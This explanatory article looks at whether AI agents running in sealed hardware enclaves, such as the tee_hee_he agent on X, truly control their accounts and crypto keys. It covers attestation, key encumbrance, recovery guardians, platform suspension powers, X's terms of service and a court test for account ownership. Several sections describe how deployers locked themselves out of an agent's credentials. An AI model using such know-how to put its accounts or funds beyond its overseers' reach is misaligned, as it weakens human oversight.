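# Platform control over the accounts of enclave-hosted AI agents: recovery, suspension and terms of service

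## Enclave agents and the accounts they claim to own

An enclave agent is an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carry them out) whose code, passwords and keys sit inside a sealed part of a computer. Its deployers, the people who build and start it, use the sealing to show outsiders that they no longer have access. But the agent acts mostly through accounts with companies, called platforms here. It posts on a social network, gets its mail from an email provider and perhaps keeps coins at an exchange. Each platform keeps the agent's account on its own servers and can reset, freeze or close it.

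### Enclaves and attestation

The administrator of an ordinary server can look at anything on it, including a password that a running program has in memory. An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter while it runs. Phones have had enclaves for years. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) gives Apple's Secure Enclave as an example and notes that cloud companies sell the same kind of protection under the name "confidential computing". In the server versions, the processor seals off sections of memory so that neither the administrator nor the operating system can inspect or tamper with what happens there (Hu, Liu and Rong, *Trustless Autonomy*, 2025), though the administrator can still switch the machine off.

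A stranger cannot see into the enclave either, so sealing alone does not assure them that the program inside won't secretly email the password to its author. Remote attestation lets them check which program is running. The hardware computes a hash of the program (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program) and signs a statement containing it. Anyone can then compute the hash of the published code and compare the two. On Intel's TDX hardware, the signed statement is called a "quote". Its four most important fields are the hash of the whole software image, an indication of whether the machine's firmware is at a version known to be secure, a chain of signatures leading back to Intel's public key, and free space that the program fills in.

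An attestation is no more useful than someone's review of the code that the fingerprint identifies. Someone with physical access to the chip can also attack it. Flashbots, a research organisation that works on the Ethereum blockchain, warns that attestations alone do not give users everything they need to rely on an enclave safely.

### Keys, accounts and tokens

Agents keep two different kinds of secret in enclaves. One is a signing key, a secret number that produces signatures anyone can check. On a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, the key alone authorises transfers from an address. People normally assume that one person holds each key, because anyone who learns it can take the assets. *Liquefaction* (2024) describes how an enclave can make that assumption false. A program holds the key, no person can use it directly, and the program's rules decide what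 it may sign. The paper calls this "key encumbrance". In its example, a voter could rent a key to a briber, with the enclave guaranteeing that the voter cannot override the briber's vote.

The other kind of secret is a credential, which is anything a platform accepts as proof that a login is allowed, such as a password, a code or an open session. A credential opens an account, which is a record on a company's server, governed by a contract that the company wrote. The company's staff can reach that record without the user's credentials. In *How my Twitter hijacks happened* (2020), an account holder relates that a Twitter employee once changed the email address on the account by mistake. Twitter's *An update on our security incident* describes attackers who used employees' credentials to get into the company's internal systems.

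Programs that read or post through an account usually use an access token instead of the password. The platform issues the token, often under the OAuth standard, to permit specified actions such as reading, posting or sending direct messages. The platform can revoke the token without changing the password.

### tee_hee_he

On 29 October 2024, an account named @tee_hee_he began posting on X (formerly Twitter). Its makers came from Nous Research, an AI company, and Teleport, a Flashbots project that began as a way to lend X accounts through an enclave. In *TEE-enabled Social Games*, Sun, MacArthur and colleagues describe a livestreamed magic show at which volunteers' accounts posted together, using credentials they had delegated. The @tee_hee_he account was lent to a program, which was supposed to have complete control of it.

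The agent held an X account, a mailbox at the email provider Cock.li, and an Ethereum wallet's signing key, which the program had generated inside the enclave. It posted every thirty minutes using an access token. ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* (2024) reports that its first post gave out its wallet address. The program's main loop and memory database also ran in the enclave, but the language model ran outside it. The program sent its queries to OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to models, and the makers acknowledged that they were trusting OpenRouter to run the queries faithfully.

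The makers of tee_hee_he wanted to prove "exclusive ownership" of its accounts, meaning that no person, themselves included, could log in, post or delete as tee_hee_he. They worried that a person could be controlling an account presented as an AI's. Truth Terminal, a chatbot by the artist Andy Ayrey, had become famous on the same network a few months earlier, and descriptions of it conflict. Hu and colleagues present it as managing its own account, while Nous Research wrote that people copied the model's replies and posted them by hand. The argument for tee_hee_he's exclusive ownership hardly depends on which is right. As long as a developer also knows the password, outsiders cannot tell which posts are the machine's, and nobody can check a promise to forget the password.

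The proof depended on the order of events. The developers gave the program the logins for the mailbox and the X account. Inside the enclave, the program generated new passwords, changed both accounts to them, and closed off the developers' other ways back in. It requested a quote only after that, putting the X username in the quote's free field. So a genuine quote containing that username, from a machine running the published code, meant that the takeover had already happened.

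The makers invited outsiders to verify all this, but doing so was not simple. Phala, the company behind the enclave software, explained that the makers could not just publish the agent's configuration file for comparison because it also contained secrets such as API keys (passwords for outside services). Phala instead used a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove a fact about a hidden file without revealing the file, to show that the configuration pointed to the published program. At that time, outsiders could download and inspect the underlying system image but could not yet rebuild it bit for bit. Whoever supplied the API keys could presumably also cancel them.

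People staked money on the claim almost at once. About half an hour after the makers announced the agent, a stranger launched a cryptocurrency token named $TEE, and ChainCatcher reported that its market value approached $50 million within six hours. The makers disowned it. Phala pointed out that the attestation data let anyone check that the agent's program had no link to the token. The data could not show whether the developers had a link to it, however, because an attestation measures only the program. A developer interviewed by Hu and colleagues said investors trust such agents because the "private keys are held by agents, not humans, so it won't be dumped", meaning that no insider can suddenly sell everything.

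The agent's exclusive access was also temporary. The makers programmed the enclave to print the account credentials to a log seven days after launch, so that a human administrator could recover the account or pass it to a new AI owner. They described this release for the accounts and did not mention the Ethereum key. They also acknowledged that the agent ran on a single machine that they could unplug. For that week, the deployers could not act as tee_hee_he, though they could still shut it down. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction for wallets, which let an agent transact without a person approving each step even though the operator may still shut down the system it runs on.

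No reliable public record shows what became of the X account after day seven. The release was due on 5 November 2024. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last change to the project's code to 7 November, but it copied the code that same evening, so it would have missed any later changes. It is unknown whether the log printed the passwords or whether anyone used them. The tee_hee_he case is therefore good evidence about a design, but it doesn't show how such an account fares over months or years.

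### Residual control

Residual control, in the sense needed for enclave agents, is the power to decide whatever a contract or a program has not already settled. Someone can have this power without a legal right to it, for example if they are able to reset an account's password. The term comes from economics. In 1983 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart were trying to work out why one firm would buy another when it could sign a contract with it instead, and their answer started from the fact that real contracts leave things out. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) divides contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which cover the rest, and defines ownership as the purchase of the residual rights. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant that signs a long contract with the coal mine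 next door. Ten years later the ash content of the coal turns out to matter, but the contract doesn't mention ash, so the mine's owner decides which coal to dig. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) uses a narrower definition, in which the owner's sole right is to exclude others from using the asset. Hart's own research later moved away from the theory, which VoxEU attributes to a critique by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, but the definition is useful even to someone with no view on why firms exist.

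The tee_hee_he program determined in advance who would know the passwords, how often the agent would post and when the secrets would be released. It could not control whether X would keep accepting the password. By Hart and Moore's test, X is in a strong position because it can shut everyone out of the account, including the agent and its makers.

### Who might regain control

A platform may suspend an agent's account for its own reasons. In the forum discussion *Seers X AI agent*, the builder of another agent that used enclaves reported that X had taken down its account over some rule. The builder was not sure which rule, but guessed that the agent had referred to a known fictional character. The builder's report gives no sign that anyone at X wanted to run the agent or knew what an enclave was. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) count account suspension and policy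 changes among the main practical risks to agents. In their scheme, even an agent that earns enough to pay its own bills remains tied to a particular host or to an account that depends on someone's verified identity. They expect agents to respond by spreading across many providers, which would make any one company's decision matter less.

The deployer may also regain access through the platform. Someone who handed over a password can write to the company, claim to be the rightful holder, and ask for a new one. If the company agrees, the deployer can get back into the account without anyone touching the enclave. Recovery bears most directly on the honesty of the original claim that no hidden person is speaking through the agent, because the claim stops being true once X gives the account back to the deployer, and followers may have no way of noticing. If X instead suspends the agent for its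 own reasons, the agent can no longer post, but the claim remains true of what it posted before.

Courts and governments can also order a company to freeze an account or hand it over. Their reasons may be unrelated to the platform's rules or the deployer's wishes, such as recovering a fraud victim's money or obtaining messages for an investigation. Qu and colleagues want the law to include a power to freeze or seize an agent's funds directly. Where a company holds those funds, a judge can direct the order to that company. These routes can overlap, as when a deployer sues the platform for the return of an account.

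People who build these agents disagree about how much this matters. Hu and colleagues distinguish autonomy, acting without continuous human oversight, from sovereignty, where no higher power can override the agent's decisions. One of their interviewees had built an agent whose enclave kept its developer out of its email and Twitter accounts, and regarded self-sovereignty as the next level after autonomy. Another objected that the agent is not really decentralised, because it interacts on centralised platforms whose servers are outside the enclave.

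An attestation covers only what runs inside the enclave. A valid quote for tee_hee_he establishes that a known program, on genuine hardware, set a password that no person had seen. It contains no measurement of X's database or of the staff and software that can change its records. The makers partly acknowledged this gap when they wrote that autonomous agents could live easily on Twitter, TikTok or Stripe if those companies ran part of their own login systems in enclaves open to attestation. Without that, the evidence shows who holds the credentials, but not who can disable them or issue new ones, or at whose request.

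## How control by a signing key differs from control of an account

Control over something like a sum of ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) or an X account consists of four powers: to act, by spending the ether or posting from the account; to exclude others from doing so; to transfer control to someone else; and to restore access after losing the key or password. The owner of a bicycle has all four, since they can ride it, lock it, sell it, and cut off the lock if they lose the key. With digital things, different parties often hold different powers, and putting a secret in an enclave affects only some of those powers.

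### The legal definition of control

The 2022 amendments to the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states adopt one by one, include Article 12, which defines control of a digital asset. New York's version took effect on 3 June 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New York Emerging Technologies Amendments to the New York Uniform Commercial Code* (2026). Herrick's *New York UCC Amendments Now in Effect* (2026) counts more than 30 other jurisdictions that have adopted the amendments in some form. Control of a "controllable electronic record", such as a bitcoin, is roughly equivalent to possession of a physical object. A buyer who obtains control of the record in good faith and without notice of a rival claim takes it free of other people's property claims.

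The New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record* (2026) reproduces the enacted wording of section 12-105. To have control, a person needs the power to enjoy "substantially all the benefit" of the record, as well as the exclusive power to prevent others from enjoying that benefit and the exclusive power to transfer control. The first power need not be exclusive. The system must also let the person readily identify themselves as the holder of these powers, and a cryptographic key or an account number is enough for this. The section does not mention restoring access, so someone with no way to recover a lost key still has control until they lose it.

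A power counts as "exclusive" even if its holder shares it with another person, or if the system has a built-in rule that will one day take the asset away. The drafters' official comments, reprinted in the Maine Legislature's *Digital Assets in Commerce*, illustrate this with hypothetical co-owners. If any two of three people must sign to move an asset, all three have control. If Mia needs Campbell's signature but Campbell can sign alone, only Campbell has control. A buyer who still needs the seller's signature does not have control, even if the seller also needs the buyer's.

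An X account holder is in much the same position as Mia. They can post only if the company's server accepts the post, while the company can alter or close the account without them. The drafters also conclude that a social media page is not a controllable electronic record, but on contractual grounds, because platforms' licences typically do not let users "(or anyone)" acquire the exclusive powers. They add that it is difficult to generalise about platforms.

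The definition fits an enclave agent awkwardly because only a "person" can have control. During tee_hee_he's first week, no human could use its Ethereum key, and the program that could use it was not a legal person. On a plain reading, nobody had legal control of the ether held under that key. A court might avoid this result, since the drafters ask for a broad and functional reading of where a person's powers come from. Someone would still have to identify the person who had control.

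### One transfer of ether

To send someone 1 ether, the agent's program writes a short message, called a transaction, containing the recipient's address, the amount, the maximum fee it will pay, and a counter called a nonce, which goes up by one with each transaction from the same address. The program then signs the message with its key. In the worked example in *Transactions*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, the fee for sending 1 ether is 0.0042 ether.

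A signature scheme consists of three procedures. Gen produces a secret key *sk* and a matching public key *pk*. Sign(*sk*, *m*) produces a signature *σ* on a message *m*. Ver(*pk*, *m*, *σ*) returns 1 if the signature is genuine and 0 if it isn't. Only Sign uses the secret key. Ver uses only public information, so any computer can run it and get the same answer.

The program sends the signed transaction to a node, a computer that keeps a copy of the ledger. According to *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, another page of the documentation, the node checks that the right key signed and that the address has enough ether, then passes the transaction to other nodes. Every twelve seconds the network randomly picks one validator, a participant who has deposited 32 ether, to assemble the next block of transactions. Other nodes re-run the transactions in the block before their validators vote for it. The block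 becomes final once validators with two-thirds of all deposited ether have voted for it, and an attacker would then have to sacrifice at least a third of the deposits to reverse it. In tests of the *Liquefaction* wallet, signing a transaction and then proving that it was in a block took 49 seconds on average, or about 17 minutes when the researchers waited for the block to become final.

No company approves the transfer at any stage, and no node needs to know who is behind the address.

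### One post on X

Before a program can post on X, it needs a developer account approved by X, a registered app and a user access token. To post, the program sends its text and the token to X's server. The server uses the token to identify the account and app, then applies X's rules for that account.

Some of these rules appear in X's current documentation. X rejects a program's reply to a post unless the post's author has mentioned the replying account or quoted one of its posts. Quoting another post through the interface requires an Enterprise plan, according to X's *Create or Edit Post*. According to X's *Create Post*, a video can be up to 20 minutes long by default, or 125 minutes if the account is verified or has a Premium subscription. If an ordinary account tries to post an hour of video, the server returns the error "403 Forbidden" with a note that this user may not post a video that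 long. The same request would succeed if X's database listed the account as Premium.

### Why X can change the answer

Ethereum's nodes accept a transfer if the signature is valid (Ver(*pk*, *m*, *σ*) = 1), the nonce is the next in order, and the balance covers the amount and the fee. X accepts a post if *f*(*request*, *D*) = 1, where *D* is X's database and *f* is the program on its server. X can change both. It can delete the token from *D*, replace the password, change the email address or mark the account as suspended. It can also rewrite *f* to stop all automated accounts from posting. Outsiders cannot repeat X's check, because *D* is private.

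Someone who runs an Ethereum node can also tamper with their own copy of the ledger. They could edit the software to accept a transfer with no valid signature, and the ether would appear to move on their machine, but the other nodes would reject the transfer. To change the result for everyone, they would have to persuade the people who run most of the network to adopt the new rule.

Overriding a key holder's control of ether is hard, though people have done it. In 2016 most of Ethereum's participants adopted a change that moved ether out of a hacker's reach, while a minority kept the old ledger as Ethereum Classic. *Proof-of-stake (PoS)* likewise describes how honest participants could remove an attacker from the network and destroy the attacker's deposit. But such changes happen in public and need many people's cooperation, whereas a single X employee with the right access can edit an account's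 record. Article 12's drafters similarly treat the possibility of a system-wide upgrade as a feature of the asset, so the holder's power still counts as exclusive.

Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, calls a private key a "bearer asset", because whoever has it has the assets, and contrasts it with the limited, revocable permissions that web services issue. The makers of tee_hee_he knew its original X password, but X stopped accepting it once the program had set a new one. They could show that they had given up the account only because X controls which password works. The key to an ordinary Ethereum address can't be replaced this way, and *Liquefaction* points out that once a person has seen it, nobody can ever prove that an enclave alone has it. The program therefore had to generate a fresh key, and an agent that inherits an old wallet must move the ether to a new address.

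### Who holds each power

The table applies the four powers to tee_hee_he in its first week. It lists what each party could technically do, whether or not a contract allowed it.

| Power | Ether under the enclave key | X account | Mailbox at Cock.li |
|---|---|---|---|
| To act | The agent | The agent; X; Cock.li, after resetting the X password by email | The agent; Cock.li |
| To exclude | The agent, against anyone without the key; the makers, against the agent, by switching it off; validators, if enough refuse its transactions | X, against everyone; the agent, against anyone except X and Cock.li; Cock.li, after a reset, against anyone except X; the makers, against the agent, by switching it off; the developer app's owner, against posts made through the app | Cock.li, against everyone; the agent, against anyone except Cock.li; the makers, against the agent, by switching it off |
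| To transfer | The agent | The agent, by handing over the password; X; Cock.li, after a reset | The agent, by handing over the password; Cock.li |
| To restore | Nobody | X; Cock.li, after a reset; the makers, if the program survives to release the passwords on day seven | Cock.li; the makers, if the program survives to release the passwords on day seven |

OpenRouter is not in the table because it held none of these powers, although it could have influenced the agent's use of them by tampering with the language model's answers.

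Cock.li appears in the X column because X would send a password-reset message to the agent's Cock.li mailbox, and a mail server's operator can ordinarily read the mail that arrives there. Nous Research chose Cock.li because an account there could have no recovery address, and described such an account as irrecoverable once the password was lost. That description applies to users, but Cock.li's operator still has the mailbox on its server and could presumably set a new password.

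### If the enclave is destroyed

Suppose a fire destroys the machine on day three and no backup exists. The timed release never happens, because the program that would have carried it out is gone. The ledger still shows the ether at the agent's address, and every node would still accept a signature from its key. But the key was one of roughly 10^77 possible numbers, so guessing it is hopeless, and no one has the authority to issue another. Article 12's drafters conclude that a holder who has a key but lacks the hardware to use it still has the power, but here the key itself is gone, so the ether is permanently lost.

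The fire also destroys the account passwords and the access token. But X still has the account, with its posts and followers. It can attach a new email address, issue a new password, and give the account to the makers or anyone else it chooses. The account could start posting again the next day under a human's control.

Splitting the power to sign into shares cannot give an agent both sole control of its ether and a way to recover it if its enclave burns. Suppose there are *n* shares, any *k* of which are enough to sign, and the enclave holds *a* of them. After a fire, the other holders can recover the ether only if *n* − *a* ≥ *k*, but under the same condition they can sign without the agent while it is still running. For example, if there are three shares, any two suffice, and the agent holds one, then the two people holding the others can recover the ether after a fire, but they can also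 take it while the agent is running. *Liquefaction* describes a two-share arrangement for certain uses, in which the enclave holds one share and the owner holds the other. Neither can sign alone, but losing either share loses the key.

A rescue could instead depend on evidence that the enclave has failed. Liquefaction keeps its keys on Oasis Sapphire, a blockchain that runs inside enclaves, and its designers devised a fallback scheme so that the keys would survive if that blockchain went offline. Anyone can post a challenge on Ethereum, along with a bounty that covers the cost of answering. If Liquefaction fails to sign the challenge within a set time, such as a week, a network of backup enclaves takes over. In the simplest version, the backup enclaves release each key to its "access manager", the person or program that controls how people may use it.

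This kind of fallback works only if the access manager cannot cause the outage. Taking down a whole blockchain is difficult, but tee_hee_he's makers could have taken the agent offline by unplugging one machine. If they had used this fallback and named themselves as access managers, they could have unplugged the machine, waited a week and collected the agent's key.

### Wallets with recovery guardians

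Someone who loses a key can sometimes still recover access to the ether. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, which the nodes run and check like any other transaction, and it can hold ether under its own rules. Some smart-contract wallets have guardians, whom Yu describes in *PASS* as trusted contacts who help restore access after someone loses a key. For example, a wallet might normally accept transactions signed with the agent's key but let any two of three named guardians replace that key with a new one.

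The guardians hold the fourth power, so access can be restored without a company or platform. Their power differs from X's because the contract, which anyone can read, fixes in advance who the guardians are and what they can do. They cannot freeze the wallet, for example, unless the contract gives them that power.

An agent with guardians no longer has the sole control that tee_hee_he's makers wanted, since two guardians could take its wallet at any time. Its control would probably still count as "exclusive" under Article 12's test. The agent's key can act without the guardians, so the agent isn't in Mia's position, and the drafters treat people who can each act alone as sharing the power.

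A waiting period would help. If the guardians have to announce a new key a week before it takes effect, and the old key can cancel the change, a working agent can block any attempt to take its wallet, and the guardians succeed only when it is silent. As with Liquefaction's fallback, whoever can switch off the machine can remove this protection, so the agent would need guardians who wouldn't cooperate with its host.

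An agent once had to keep its ether in a contract to use guardians. A newer type of Ethereum transaction, which *Transactions* lists as type 4, lets an ordinary key's address run a contract's code. An agent could use one to add recovery rules to its existing address, if it did so before the fire. But the original key would still work, so this could not make an address safe again once a person had seen its key.

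Other wallets do rely on a company. Yu describes services that hide the key from users and tie the wallet to an email address or other login, which makes recovery easier. If an agent used one of these services and access to its email were enough to recover the wallet, its mail provider would have power over its ether as well as its X account.

### Several users of one key

Key encumbrance, in which an enclave holds a key and a program controls what it may sign, also complicates the comparison, because the ledger shows only that the right key signed, not who asked for the signature.

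*Liquefaction* expresses the program's rules as a function Γ(*P*, *m*, *st*), which gives 1 if player *P* may have a signature on message *m* when the system is in state *st*, and 0 otherwise. If an address holds 15 ether, the rules might let Alice spend up to 5 during the next week and let Bob spend the other 10. Neither of them sees the key. Once the program grants Alice her share, nobody can take it back before the week ends, including the person who set up the wallet.

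The program also has to limit the late use of signatures, since Alice could get a transfer signed during her week and submit it after the week ends. Liquefaction's program signs only transactions that use the address's current nonce. Ethereum accepts each nonce once, so Alice can have at most one usable transfer left over.

People can even transfer control of an entire address without leaving a trace on the ledger. Liquefaction tested this with a "soulbound" token, which cannot move from the address that receives it. Flashbots had issued such tokens to its employees and agreed to send one to an address whose key was in an enclave. The program there could only transfer the key securely to another program. The researchers could have upgraded it to sell access to the token, but they gave the key to a real Flashbots employee instead, and the token stayed at the same address throughout. Yu extends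 the idea to a wallet in which many users hold private subaccounts behind one address. Payments between the subaccounts never appear on the blockchain, and from outside the wallet looks like an ordinary user's.

Keeping an agent's key in an enclave doesn't necessarily give the agent sole control of its ether. The program might contain a rule to sign whatever the deployer asks it to. Only a review of the attested code would reveal this rule, because the ledger would look the same with or without it. *Liquefaction* discusses proofs of "complete knowledge" as a defence against encumbrance. These proofs show that somebody has unrestricted access to a key, so they don't help the maker of an enclave agent show that nobody does.

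### Validators who decline a transaction

A valid Ethereum transaction takes effect only when a validator includes it in a block. Validators can therefore refuse to process an agent's transfers, much as X can refuse its posts.

A few refusals only delay the agent's transaction, because the network draws a new validator every twelve seconds. If a fraction *p* of validators refuse, and each draw is independent, the agent waits about 12/(1 − *p*) seconds on average. If 90% refuse, the average wait is two minutes, and the chance that every validator drawn in an hour refuses is 0.9^300, or about 2 in 100 trillion. These figures would be too optimistic if most validators got their blocks from a few specialised builders, since *p* would then depend on those builders' decisions. The agent can offer a larger tip to whoever includes its transaction.

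If validators with a majority of the deposited ether refused to include the agent's transaction and also voted against any block that contained it, they could keep it off the ledger for as long as they kept cooperating. The honest minority could build on its own version of the chain and ask exchanges and apps to follow, but that would take a great deal of coordination for one agent's payment.

Even a majority that blocked the agent completely could not spend its ether, because it would still lack a valid signature. Some other tokens are less secure because their issuers can freeze them. X can stop the agent from posting and can also give its account to someone else.

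## Who owns an account under the terms of service

The makers of tee_hee_he said that it had "exclusive ownership" of its accounts, which is a stronger claim than that nobody else knew the passwords. To infer ownership from sole knowledge of the passwords, one has to assume, roughly, that whoever alone holds an account's credentials controls the account, and that whoever controls an account owns it.

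### From passwords to ownership

During tee_hee_he's first week, the agent had nearly sole possession of the credentials. But Cock.li could probably have reset the X password by email at any moment, which would have ended that.

It is less clear that sole possession of the credentials amounts to control. It prevents strangers and the makers from controlling the account, but not X, which doesn't need a password to do so.

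The step from control to ownership is even weaker. A tenant who changes the locks and holds the only keys can keep the landlord out, but the landlord still owns the flat. Ownership does follow from residual control on Grossman and Hart's definition, but X has that control over the account. The argument seems to work only because "control" first means being the only one who can log in and then means having final authority over the account.

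The agent's makers defined true property as what one can independently defend. The agent could defend its X account against its makers and against anyone guessing passwords, but not against X, so by the makers' standard the account was not its true property. It could defend its ether better, though not perfectly.

The standard is also too strict to describe most property. Few homeowners could hold off a determined gang, but they still own their houses because police and courts would take their side. Ownership of an account, in this ordinary sense, depends on whose side a court would take, and a court would probably start with the contract.

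### What X's users agree to

*Personal Non-Transferable License to Use Software* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reproduces X's licence clause as it stood on 1 October 2026. The clause gives each user a personal, non-assignable licence to use X's software. The user may not assign, give, sell, share or otherwise transfer this licence to "any other individual or entity" without X's express written consent. X's current terms took effect on 9 October 2026. X's summary of the changes, *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), doesn't mention the licence, so this wording probably still applies. A much older version of the terms, which X replaced on 15 November 2024 according to its *California Terms of Service Report*, covered tee_hee_he's first week.

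Read strictly, the clause covers only software, not accounts or usernames. X deals with those in a separate policy, *Authenticity* (2025), which forbids trading, buying, selling or soliciting access to accounts, including by "temporary or permanent transfer". The ban appears in a list of spam tactics, next to paying for likes. The same policy lets social media managers run accounts for other people, so X sometimes allows someone other than the account holder to post.

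The makers of tee_hee_he could argue that handing the account to a program didn't break these rules. They sold nothing, and a program is neither an individual nor an entity, so they transferred nothing to anyone. This defence is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that the agent owns the account. The account still belongs to whoever had it before, unless the handover did transfer it, in which case the makers probably needed X's consent. A service that rented accounts to strangers through an enclave would find it harder to defend itself, because the policy expressly covers temporary transfers.

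X also reserves wide powers to suspend or close accounts. Its May 2026 terms, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Account Termination for Commercial Inviability or Legal Risk*, allow this if X reasonably believes that the user has broken its rules, that the user creates risk or possible legal exposure for X, that the account should be removed because of unlawful conduct or long inactivity, or that serving the user is "no longer commercially viable". For users outside Europe, the terms also allow X to close an account for "any other reason or no reason at our convenience", as far as the law permits.

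According to ConductAtlas, the version for the EU and the UK leaves that sentence out, possibly because of consumer protection law. A deployer in Berlin could therefore insist that X name one of the listed grounds, while a deployer in Chicago might get no reason. ConductAtlas's summary of the October version still lists inactivity, legal exposure and commercial viability as grounds. The difference may be small in practice, since "possible legal exposure" could apply to almost any autonomous agent.

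Gmail users have somewhat more protection on paper than X users. Google's general terms, in the version that took effect in May 2024, also make the software licence personal and non-assignable. But they tie account closure to serious or repeated breach, a legal requirement, or conduct that causes harm or liability, and have no equivalent of X's "no reason" wording. With some exceptions, Google also promises to give advance notice where reasonably possible, explain its reason and let the user fix the problem. These terms do not give users ownership of their accounts, but they make an arbitrary closure easier to contest.

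### Who the contract is with

The terms of service are a contract between the user and X Corp., or X Internet Unlimited Company for users in the EU, the UK and a few neighbouring countries. The user must be someone the law recognises as able to make a contract, which an AI agent is not. The developers of tee_hee_he had the account's login before the program did, so the user was presumably whichever developer, or developer's employer, had opened the account.

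The account still had the same user after the password changed. Under ordinary contract law, someone who delegates a contractual duty remains bound by it unless the other party agrees to release them, and nothing suggests that X released anyone.

An agent might instead open its own account from inside the enclave. The E-SIGN Act of 2000, the American federal law on electronic contracts, recognises an agreement made by a program if the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. A court would therefore look for a person behind the program, most likely the deployer. If it found none, there might be no contract, and the agent would then be using X without even a licence. An agent that posts through X's programming interface is also subject to X's developer terms, which set a minimum age and allow someone to accept on behalf of a company or other legal entity. To limit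 their own liability, a deployer could perhaps set up a company and have it accept the terms.

The deployer's duties continue after the handover. The October 2026 changes state that users are responsible for their use of X, "including features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf". This probably refers to features that X itself provides, because the sentence is about use of X's services. But the older wording, which ConductAtlas (2026) quotes, already made users responsible for whatever they create or post, including "outputs". X's authenticity policy also holds them ultimately responsible for outside applications they authorise, and its automation rules add further duties.

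If an enclave agent broke X's terms by collecting 3 million posts in a day, X could claim $45,000, because the terms set damages of $15,000 for every million posts accessed in violation within 24 hours. X can't sue the agent, even if the agent holds $450,000 in ether. It would have to sue the deployer, who could not have logged in to stop the agent and could only have switched off the machine.

The deployer may not hear about changes to the terms or about a suspension. X treats anyone who kept using its services on or after 9 October 2026 as having agreed to the new terms. A program that posts every thirty minutes, as tee_hee_he did, would have accepted them within half an hour without any person reading them. X also promises reasonable efforts to notify users of a suspension, by email or at the next login. In tee_hee_he's case, the email would have gone to a mailbox that its makers had locked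 themselves out of. A deployer could have the program forward any mail from X, which would keep them informed without letting them post.

### In re Vital Pharmaceutical

Courts have seldom had to decide who owns a social media account. *In re Vital Pharmaceutical* (2023), from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out a general test. Vital made the energy drink Bang and promoted it through more than 50 social media accounts. In March 2023, while the bankrupt company was trying to sell its business, its board fired the founder and chief executive, Jack Owoc, and his wife Megan, who ran the marketing. The Owocs refused to hand over the passwords to three accounts, on Instagram, TikTok and Twitter, whose names all combined "bangenergy" and "ceo".

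While the case was pending, the court barred the Owocs from posting and ordered them to give Vital the logins. Goldman's *Who Owns Social Media Accounts?* reports that Vital couldn't post either, in case the Owocs won.

Judge Peter Russin asked who owned "the rights to" the accounts, meaning whatever rights a user has, even if only a licence, rather than who owned the accounts outright. Because none of the platforms was a party, his test applies only between rival users and does not address the platform's own position.

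Russin's test relies on three kinds of evidence. The first is a documented property interest, which is an agreement, such as the platform's terms or an employee handbook, that indicates who has the rights. The second is control over access, which means that one party can log in and keep everyone else out, "other than the social media platform", and can show that it has this power. Russin borrowed this part from Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code. The article does not cover social media pages, but he thought its idea of control was useful for disputes between users. The third is use, which covers how people have run the account, including who created it, whose name it bears, what it promotes, and whether followers would think they were following the same account under a new owner.

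In this test, a presumption is a provisional answer that the other side can try to overturn. The table shows how the evidence combines in a dispute between A and B.

| Documented interest | Control over access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A owns the rights, and the inquiry ends |
| A | B | The court presumes A owns them; B's control will rarely overturn this, but use may |
| A | Neither | The court presumes A owns them, but use may overturn this |
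| Neither | A | The court presumes A owns them, but use may overturn this |
| Neither | Neither | Use decides |

Vital's case fell into the last row. Neither side produced account-opening papers or relied on the platforms' terms. Vital's handbook gave the company ownership of employees' "inventions", but its definition of that term didn't mention social media accounts, and it was unclear whether the Owocs had ever signed the handbook. Jack Owoc said he kept the passwords, but he had shared them with employees, who posted without his approval.

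His control of the TikTok account was especially doubtful. When he had to give the court the account's password, he couldn't find it. He couldn't reset it either, because the confirmation emails were going to an address he didn't know. He had to subpoena TikTok to learn that the address belonged to Vital.

The remaining question was how the accounts had been used. The Owocs had submitted 284 recent posts, which Russin sorted by content. He counted 95 as plain advertisements, and another 111 showed Bang products or logos or carried a Bang hashtag. About 15% promoted Owoc's persona as a fitness enthusiast, which Russin found almost indistinguishable from Vital's marketing. Fewer than 10% were purely personal, such as birthday and anniversary greetings. Vital won the ownership dispute without a trial.

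The decision comes from a single bankruptcy court, which presumed that Florida law applied, and it was under appeal in December 2024. Courts elsewhere could rule differently. A Texas bankruptcy court had earlier presumed, in *In re CTLI* (2015), that an account bearing a business's name belonged to the business. Russin rejected that rule because it gave too little weight to influencers whose own personality attracts followers.

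### The test and an enclave agent

Suppose one of the firms behind tee_hee_he went bankrupt during that first week, and its creditors claimed the X account against the developer who had opened it.

Judging by the documents, the developer probably has the strongest initial claim to the account, because they accepted X's terms. An employment contract or an agreement between the firms might override that claim. The public announcement that the agent owned its accounts is not an agreement, because the agent can't be a party to one. A creditor might still use it as evidence that the developer had not meant to keep the account.

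The agent's attestation is far better evidence of control over access than anything Owoc had, and it is hard to think of a better way to "readily identify" who holds the power. But the agent is not a claimant, and neither of the claimants can log in. The developer built the enclave to show that they do not control the account, which weakens any argument that the program is merely their tool and its control is theirs, much as a company controls what is in its safe. Goldman objected in Vital's case that control of an account doesn't reveal whose interests the person in control is serving, and the objection applies more strongly to a program.

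As worded, the test makes an exception for the social media platform's power over the account but not for the email provider's. Cock.li could probably have reset the X password, so nobody had strictly exclusive access. A court would be unlikely to require strict exclusivity, because nearly every account depends on someone's mail server and hardly any user would pass.

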